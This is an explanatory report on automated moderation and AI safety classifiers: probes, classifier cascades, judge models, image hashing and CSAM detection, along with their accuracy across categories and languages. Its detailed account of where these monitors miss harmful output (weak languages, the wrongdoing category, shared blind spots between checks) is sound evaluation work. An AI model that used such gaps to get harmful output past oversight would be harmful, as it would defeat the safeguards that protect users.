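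Camille Hanson and her husband, for example, ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March, Constantin writes, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she could not ask for another review. Constantin describes the appeal as automated. If no person took part, that seems to conflict with the Digital Services Act's rule against leaving complaints to machines alone, and with Meta's promise to keep people involved in appeals over disabled accounts. Meta told the New York Times, which first reported the story, that its older tools had made all five of the bans the paper asked about. That may mean the new systems weren't responsible for those bans, but it doesn't explain how the appeals went wrong.

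Both sides could be right about accuracy, because Meta's figures are averages. In an invented example, human reviewers make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language. The AI makes 75 per 1,000 in the major languages, which account for 80% of decisions, and 135 per 1,000 in smaller languages. The AI then averages 87 mistakes per 1,000, 13% fewer than the humans. Meta's statement would be true in this case, even though the AI makes 35% more mistakes than the humans in the smaller languages.

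Another Meta figure, from *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. It is even less helpful because it is a share of everything people posted, not of what Meta removed. If the imagined service wrongly blocked 0.1% of all outputs, it would make 10,000 wrongful blocks a day, as many as there are breaches. Precision would then be 50% even if the service blocked every breach.

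In a fair test, the AI and ordinary human reviewers would judge the same random sample of posts, with extra posts from the smaller languages. Experts who speak each language and know the local politics would supply the reference labels, without knowing which verdict came from whom. Meta would then publish precision and recall for each language and each rule, along with the number of posts behind each figure. It should also say how much time the human reviewers had, because it is not hard to outperform a contractor who has a few seconds per post.

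If a model supplies the reference labels, the test may mainly show that two models agree. According to Meta's integrity report, the company has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. But human labels aren't stable. In the same report, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in a quarter, a bigger shift than the 13% in dispute, apparently because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow.

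I think Meta's averages are believable but don't answer the employees' complaint. The employees' accounts have their own bias, since people inside a shrinking team hear about the AI's failures and rarely about the posts it got right. But they also describe losing colleagues who could correct mistakes, and no accuracy test would measure that loss. Measuring it would require data on how many people appeal, how long they wait, whether a person reads the appeal, and how often Meta reverses its decisions. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

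### What the work does to reviewers

Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to machines, and its critics might well agree. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* strongly opposes the cuts, but it also says that moderation has long depended on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced moderation to Kenya to save money, and that critics have called Sama, its long-time partner there, a sweatshop because of low pay and mistreatment.

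Automation reduces the number of reviewers needed, but it can make the job worse for those who remain. On the imagined service, a reviewer sees about 77 breaches a shift when reading flagged outputs, compared with about one when reading outputs at random. Sorting by severity also puts the most disturbing breaches first. An operator can reduce this exposure by blurring images until the reviewer needs the detail, rotating people between queues and limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst material. These measures lower the number of outputs each person can review in a day, so an operator that uses them needs more than 104 reviewers.

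## Reviewing text

Operators have four main techniques for picking out texts to block or send to a reviewer. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive to run. None of them detects whether AI wrote a text, which is a separate problem.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | How to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The text | Any matches | Edit the list |
| Activation probe | Internal data from the model writing the text | A score for each token | Label new examples and retrain |
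| Classifier with fixed categories | The text | A label or score per category | Label new examples and retrain |
| Model that reads a policy | The text and the written rule | A verdict, often with reasoning | Edit the rule |

### Word lists

A word list can only detect whether a particular string of characters is present. This is enough to enforce some rules, such as a ban on repeating a password or linking to a known scam site, and new entries take effect immediately.

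Matching text against a word list is a poor way to find harmful meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which has no slur for a list to match. Lists also flag harmless text, such as instructions to "kill" a computer process. If a listed word occurs in one acceptable answer in 500, it causes about 20,000 false flags a day on the imagined service. An entry for the juice box emoji would catch the antisemitic code, but it would also flag many harmless messages about packed lunches.

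Trained models can also come to rely on keywords. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for requests, warns that such a model will catch many harmful requests but also block journalists, teachers and people supporting victims, who need to use the same words.

### Activation probes

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a harm score. It adds little computation because the model already produces the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

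Probes require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model and receives only text cannot use them. Operators that use probes also have to train new ones whenever they replace the model.

Even small probes can be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in test transcripts, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. A general language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional GPU reduced the main model's output by 0.6%. The comparison probably favours the probe, because a language model labelled the training and test passages by the same procedure and only the probe learned from those labels.

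Long texts are a known weakness of probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. One cause is averaging across tokens, which hides short harmful passages. In a 10,000-token document, a harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up only 0.5% of the average. Their better probes used the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text instead.

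### Classifiers with fixed categories

To build a conventional classifier, people label thousands of examples under an existing policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has no direct access to the policy. It infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so flagging a text as unsafe means that the text resembles those examples.

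An operator that uses another company's classifier also adopts that company's rules. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three classifiers on the same dialogues. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the annotated items and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine-tenths of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical advice and so includes a lot of ordinary therapy. Without that category, its rate would have been about 3%. Llama Guard was working as designed, but a counselling service would have to switch that category off.

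Conversely, classifiers can miss harm that falls outside their categories. In tests reported by *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

More careful training examples can help a classifier separate harmful text from harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its policy into 2,940 subcategories and generates harmless counterparts for the harmful examples in each. A counterpart keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the intent, so the classifier can't tell the two apart by keywords. Changing the policy still requires generating new examples and retraining the classifier.

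### Models that read a policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, is a judge model trained specifically for this work. It takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator of the image generator in the earlier example could have tried out every draft of a comparable text rule in an afternoon.

The verdicts are far from perfect. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger version managed this for 46.3% of texts. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than that, since a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get the same score. On two public test sets, the larger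 version's F1 was 82.9% and 79.3%.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. It also warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given. An operator that owes users a reason for a decision shouldn't simply paste that reasoning into the notice.

More detailed instructions don't reliably make a model more accurate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested three prompts with four general models on 1,400 requests. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time when the prompt only asked whether a request was harmful, and 89.8% when a longer prompt also listed the 11 categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer prompt. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found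 that models with good scores on ordinary benchmarks made new kinds of mistakes when they had to apply one written criterion at a time. For one of the three criteria, they mostly overreacted to surface features of the text. So although editing a policy takes minutes, the operator has to test each new version on labelled examples before relying on it.

The other limit is compute. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total compute on this kind of safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to find texts on subjects such as biology or self-harm, and the reasoning model reviews only those.

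### A cascade in numbers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is the best-documented cascade of this kind. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. To change the rules, it has to edit that document, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

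A probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, so 0 means a 50% probability of harm and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (5%). The final score is −0.25, or 44%, so the exchange would pass. If the classifier had given it −1 (27%), the final score would be 0.65, or 66%, and the system would refuse.

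Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on production traffic and recorded what it would have refused. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. On the imagined service, the probe would send 550,000 exchanges a day to the second classifier, which would clear more than 99% of them, and the system would refuse the other 5,000.

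Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs. The last column applies their refusal rates to the imagined service.

| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Refusal rate | Refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
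| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The last step saves so much compute because it makes screening take almost none. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and ran on all traffic, while the second ran on about 10% of it. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. With a probe in front, the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much, which agrees with the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional compute at about 1%.

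The cheapest design would refuse 1,400 more exchanges a day than the cascade of two classifiers. A refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were justified. Checking all 5,000 refusals at 30 seconds each would keep about five people busy every day. This rate is for one subject, so an operator that ran ten such systems for ten subjects could refuse as many as 50,000 exchanges a day.

Harmful exchanges that the probe wrongly passes never reach the second classifier.

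In Kramár and colleagues' system, a probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and a language model judged the cases in between, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. This design lets the probe block a request without a second check, which Anthropic's system doesn't allow.

A broad filter harms users much more when it blocks queries than when it escalates them. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Recognising that a question is about biology is much easier than recognising what the person wants to do with the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

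### Judging the answer with the request

A classifier that sees only the answer must give the same score to identical replies, even when the user's request makes one of them harmful. For example, "Yes, and hardly anyone will notice" is good advice for someone who asks about replacing butter with margarine in a cake, but harmful as a reply to someone who wants to hide a camera in a guest bathroom.

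The second row of the table shows the effect of Anthropic replacing two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that reads both together. The refusal rate fell by almost half, and in Anthropic's own tests the new design had fewer than half as many serious failures per thousand attempts. Part of that gain may have come from model size, because the old answer classifier was smaller. The new design also needed 50% more compute, but the cascade later saved more than that increase.

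Reviewing the answer along with the request can also improve detection. Waibl and colleagues tested most systems first on requests alone and then on matching pairs of requests and answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 64.6% of the harmful requests but 92.1% of the harmful pairs, and Llama Guard 4 improved from 70.4% to 82.3%. The pairs leave out hate speech, but that explains little of these gains. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 74.1% to 69.9%.

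A classifier that sees the request may learn to flag any answer to a harmful request, even a refusal. Alfano and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each passage of a conversation separately, so that a refusal counts as harmless even if the request before it was harmful. The probe's score should then fall again once the model refuses.

### Judging half a sentence

Classifiers for streamed answers are awkward to train because labels usually apply to complete exchanges. Two answers might both start "To clean the tank, first drain it", but one continues with safe instructions and the other with a way to produce a toxic gas. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless.

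Cunningham and colleagues got round this by giving each token a training weight that grows exponentially with its current score, so a token with a logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe can then give the opening of an answer a low score with almost no penalty, even if the answer later becomes harmful, but a confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a large penalty.

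False alarms matter more in streaming because every token is checked and a single false alarm stops the answer. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000. If the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 0.5% of harmless 500-token answers, or about 50,000 a day on the imagined service. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in deployment, so that a single odd token can't end an answer, although this makes the probe react slightly later.

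Another solution is to hold the answer in a buffer and check it one sentence at a time, as the classifier described in *SentGuard* (2026) does. This seems a sensible compromise for most chatbots, since readers will hardly notice a delay of one sentence. Kavumba and colleagues' forecasting classifier needs only the text, so it also works for operators who can't see a model's activations.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that its streaming monitor, after reading only the first 18% of an answer on average, performed about as well as classifiers that read the full text. Like the forecasting results, this result provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful near the end.

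### Accuracy by category

Waibl and colleagues made the widest comparison from 2026, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. They had developed none of the systems themselves. They tested how well 23 systems review outputs, using 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of requests and answers. One language model wrote the answers and another paraphrased them.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, a specialised classifier, had a recall of 95.8%, and GPT-5.2, used as a judge, had 95.4%. Neither had any false positives. The difference in recall isn't statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per item and GPT-5.2 took 1.12. At the measured prices, checking 10 million outputs a day would cost about $860 with Qwen3Guard and $9,500 with GPT-5.2. Processing many texts at once would cut the cost of Qwen3Guard to about $110. A small Mistral model had the highest recall, 96.1%, but it also flagged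 6.9% of the harmless pairs, which would mean almost 690,000 false flags a day at that volume.

Recall varied a lot by category, with 100 harmful pairs in each:

| Category | Average of 23 systems | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | GPT-5.2 | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 71.5% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 43.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmful manipulation | 77.9% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 53.0% | 32.0% |
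| Sexual content | 85.6% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Self-harm | 86.4% | 91.0% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Privacy | 88.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 89.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Illegal activities | 90.8% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Harm to minors | 92.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 93.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 84.0% |
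| Physical harm | 95.3% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

"Integrity and quality" includes behavior that many policies wouldn't forbid, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. The low scores for this category and for manipulation may partly reflect differences between the test's categories and the classifiers' policies. OpenAI's service, for example, has no category for manipulation. Hate speech appears only in the test of requests, where average recall was 73.3%. GPT-5.2 detected 64.4% of hate speech, compared with 89.5% of harmful requests overall, so operators should check a classifier's scores in the categories they care about, as well as its total score, before choosing it.

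### Accuracy by language

Most classifiers do best in English. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *UbuntuGuard* on conversations in English and ten African languages. They started from questions written by experts in six African countries, had language models write rules and conversations, and translated these by machine. Each model had to decide whether the AI's side of the conversation broke the rules, and was scored by F1.

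| Model | All in English | Rules in English, conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The last two are classifiers with fixed categories, so it is unfair to test them on custom rules. The first four can take custom rules as input, but all of them lost at least 10 points when the conversation was in an African language, and more when the rules were translated too. An operator using one of these four would do better to keep its policy in English, whatever language its users speak.

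With everything translated, the error rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test conversations, and poor translation may have caused some of the errors. Even so, a service with many users in Malawi, where people speak Nyanja, would be unwise to rely on an automated verdict.

Differences between classifiers also show up in languages with far more training data. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, compares several classifiers on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 trailed the developers' own 4-billion-parameter classifier by 13 to 15 F1 points in English and by more in the other languages. OpenAI's published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages come from exam questions and don't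 measure how well it classifies texts.

An unbalanced training set can make a classifier flag harmless text or miss harmful text. If most of the Swahili in the set is harmful, for example, the classifier may learn to treat Swahili itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids this by using the same 46 languages for harmful and harmless examples.

### Why live traffic is harder than a benchmark

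Public benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between good classifiers. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested specialised and general models on ten public test sets, and many of the models exceeded 95% F1 on several sets. The same models did substantially worse on ISE, another test set used in the paper.

One reason is the choice of examples. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline requests, the ones reviewers argue about. Many sets also include text written by models, which tends to be cleaner and more uniform than what people type and may carry traces of the model that wrote it. In an early run of the same comparison, a small Mistral model had a suspiciously high recall of 97%, and another Mistral model had written the synthetic examples. After the examples were paraphrased, its recall fell to 94%, while no other system's changed much. Some classifiers' training data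 also overlaps with the test data. *Safety-Flag* reports this for WildGuard and Aegis on the benchmarks that share their names.

The rarity of breaches makes a bigger difference. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a recall of 90.5%. At the same error rates, it would catch 9,050 of the imagined service's 10,000 breaches and wrongly flag about 430,000 acceptable texts, so its precision would be 2% and its F1 about 4%.

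That is too pessimistic, because benchmarks contain many harmless texts that were chosen to look harmful, and most live conversations don't include such texts. Wrong labels may also make a classifier look worse than it is. HaloGuard's developers reviewed its remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled, though they have an interest in that conclusion.

A perfect score on harmless texts can also mislead. Qwen3Guard flagged none of Waibl and colleagues' 300 harmless pairs, but because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.3%. On the imagined service, that could mean between zero and 130,000 false flags a day. By the same calculation, an operator would need about 7,700 acceptable outputs with no false flags to show that the rate is below 0.05%.

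## Reviewing images

Operators review images with both hash lists and classifiers, but classifiers matter more for an image generator because nearly all its output is new.

### Matching known images

An ordinary hash matches only exact copies of a file. If someone changes one pixel or saves the picture at a lower quality, the hash changes completely and the match fails, even if the picture looks the same.

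A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. In one of the simplest versions, software shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each other square. The resulting 64 bits barely change when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their bits differ. PDQ, a widely used method from Meta, produces a 256-bit hash. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and operators commonly treat a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. A higher limit would catch more heavily altered copies but produce more false matches. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes a typical search for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The service hashes the image, looks it up in an index of known material, and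 returns every match with its distance.

Hash matching can't find a newly generated image, however closely its subject resembles that of an image on the list. Two images made from the same request usually arrange light and dark differently, so blocking the first doesn't block the second. For an image generator, matching is mainly useful for checking uploads, when someone submits a known picture for editing. It can also find copies of a generated image that someone has already added to a list.

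Operators therefore use matching and classifiers together. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the company matches hashes to find known abuse images and runs a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn on uploads to find new ones.

### Classifiers for new images

Most operators could collect their own images of violence or nudity to train a classifier. But possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so very few organisations can train a CSAM classifier or test one they have bought. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports fewer than five CSAM classifiers on the market.

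In November 2026, OpenAI released such a classifier, free to vetted organisations. It also published a model card, which describes how the model was built and how well it performs (OpenAI, 2026). No other maker of a child safety classifier publishes one, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tipline for such material.

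Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also estimated that flagged images would be about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number among 52 flags instead of 100 multiplies precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, by 1.9. The estimates don't give the precision of either tool, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. Either way, reviewers would look at about half as many images to find the same amount of abuse.

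Three companies that tested the classifier early reported figures that measure different things. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning people.

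With 72% precision, more than a quarter of the reports an organisation sent to investigators could be unconfirmed if it automatically reported every high-confidence flag. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that, to get access, organisations must first have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

The model card also shows a serious gap in recall between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed images in the first group about two and a half to four times as often. An average over all images would have hidden this. The cause is unknown, and nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish such figures.

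### Real and synthetic abuse images

OpenAI's classifier gives a separate signal for whether abuse material may be AI-generated. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that police and nonprofits are finding it harder to keep up with the volume. A wholly generated image may not show a real child, and investigators who mistake it for a photograph may spend days searching for someone who doesn't exist, delaying help for real children who may still be in danger.

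Mistaking a real photograph for a generated one is the worse error, since it could send an urgent case to the bottom of the queue. A generated image can also have a real victim if someone made it from a photograph of a child. The signal is therefore better for deciding what investigators look at first than what they can ignore. An operator reviewing its own model's outputs already knows that AI made them, so it needs this signal mainly for uploads.

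### Checks on the request, the upload and the finished image

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points. Classifiers first screen the request and block it if it appears to break policy. If it passes, a monitoring model trained to reason about content policies checks all the text and images going into the generator, including user uploads. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

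For the next version, OpenAI added a check that considers the uploaded image and the request together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A photo of a colleague is acceptable on its own, and a request to remove the clothes might refer to a shop dummy, but the combination can reveal an attempt to make a forbidden picture.

The last check must also cover any text in the image, because image generators can now draw long passages of legible text. OpenAI had Images 2.0 draw material such as infographics about dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI now uses a monitor to apply a biological safety policy, adapted for images, to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and described its precision and recall as comparable to those of its text safeguards,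 but gave no figures.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of breaches. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%, because the second catches 90% of what gets past the first. If they miss the same breaches, together they still miss 10%. The imagined service would miss 100 breaches a day in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 show where a real system falls between these extremes. The company used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and recorded which checks would have caught each result. An automated grader judged every image ten times and, by consensus, marked 685 of 3,112 as violating policy. The published totals give this breakdown of the 685:

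| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Request check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image check alone had a recall of 87.3% and the request check alone had 77.2%. Together they caught 658 images, or 96.1%. The request check added 60 images, or 8.8 percentage points, to what the image check caught. Checking requests first would also avoid generating many images that the image check would have blocked.

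If the misses were independent, both checks would have missed 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the violating images, or about 20. Both actually missed 27 (3.9%). The request check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught, but only 69% of those it missed, so the checks seem to share some weaknesses. The evidence is not strong, since a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

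Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools before drawing. In this mode, the grader marked 464 of 6,944 images as violating. The image check caught 76.9% of them, the request check 47.8%, and the two together 87.5%. If the two checks had missed images independently, together they would have missed 12.0%, almost the same as the 12.5% that OpenAI measured. The misses were closer to independent than in the standard mode, but each check was weaker, so the combined system missed three times as large a share of violating images as it did in that mode.

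However, users were no worse off, because undetected violating images made up 0.8% of everything generated in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer violating images. Those it did produce were probably harder to recognise. A check's recall can therefore fall when the model it checks gets safer, so recall alone is a poor basis for comparing two products.

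OpenAI's summary measure has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't penalize blocking acceptable images. It counts an outcome as safe if the grader accepted the image or the checks blocked it. Standard mode scored 99.1%, but a system that blocked every image would score 100%. Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports how often the checks block acceptable images, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many users the checks would wrongly refuse.

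### Results for Images 2.5

In the September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts ended with an unsafe image being shown. Another 21.9% ended in a block, and 77.0% produced a safe image. So most of the apparent safety came from what the model drew, not from the review. To isolate the review, we can leave out the safe images and calculate what share of the remaining outcomes the safeguards blocked:

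21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09) = 95%

The same calculation for each policy gives very different results.

| Policy | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe outcomes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.00% | 100% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 94% |
| Other | 1.64% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 78% |

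Sexual content and wrongdoing may differ because nudity is visible in the picture, while an image made for a fraud can look like an ordinary receipt. The model also produced a safe image for 86.9% of the wrongdoing prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, leaving the review to stop almost all the other images from sexual prompts.

Some of these percentages depend on very few images. The published figures are consistent with about 193 sexual prompts, with one unsafe image shown, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, with 25 blocked and seven shown. The 78% would then be 25 of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 89%. The perfect score for extremism appears to come from six blocked prompts.

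Automated graders set the labels, which OpenAI acknowledges may contain errors. If the grader and the monitor both miss a hateful symbol, the image counts as safe and doesn't lower the measured recall. Running the grader again wouldn't correct a mistake it makes every time. The blocked share may also be slightly too high, because OpenAI counts every adversarial prompt that the safeguards stopped, and some of those prompts might have produced harmless images.

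The prompts were designed to cause failures. Real users make far fewer forbidden requests, which may be easier or harder to catch. The 1.09% is therefore not a sensible basis for estimating how many unsafe images people see among the 4 billion a week that OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says they create with its products. If the 95% did apply to the imagined service's 10,000 daily breaches, about 470 would still reach users.

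Figures from different cards aren't comparable either. In the April test, Images 2.0 let through unsafe images for about 0.9% of prompts. When OpenAI used the same product as a baseline for Images 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed between the tests. Even within the Images 2.5 card, the improvement from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% for Images 2.5 is not statistically significant. OpenAI has since replaced Images 2.5 with Images 2.6, so these results describe the safeguards of earlier releases. *Deployment safety* lists a separate card for Images 2.6.

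### An outside test

The results looked much worse in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested three moderation tools on 1,500 images labelled by people. The images came from five open models with their external safety filters turned off. Eight annotators rated the images for five kinds of harm, from none to extreme, and each image received at least four votes. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so people elsewhere might have judged stereotypes and hate speech differently.

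The tools were OpenAI's free moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Each cell gives precision, then recall, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | OpenAI moderation | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence and gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
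| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100.0% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

These percentages imply that OpenAI's tool found about 56 of some 184 sexual images and wrongly flagged only one other image. Its precision was excellent, but breaches made up 12% of the test set. With the same error rates on the imagined service, and assuming for simplicity that all its breaches were sexual images, the tool would flag about 3,000 breaches and 7,600 acceptable images a day, so its precision would fall to 29%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single false flag.

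Some of the misses occurred because the main results count even mildly sexual images as unsafe, including those with suggestive clothing or poses. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted mild images as safe, recall for OpenAI's tool rose to 44.4%, with a precision of 96.5%. That recall is still low, which casts doubt on other research that relies on the tool. Leng and colleagues used it to label 82,880 generated images because it agreed best with their human labels. Given its low recall, they probably underestimated how often the models produced sexual images.

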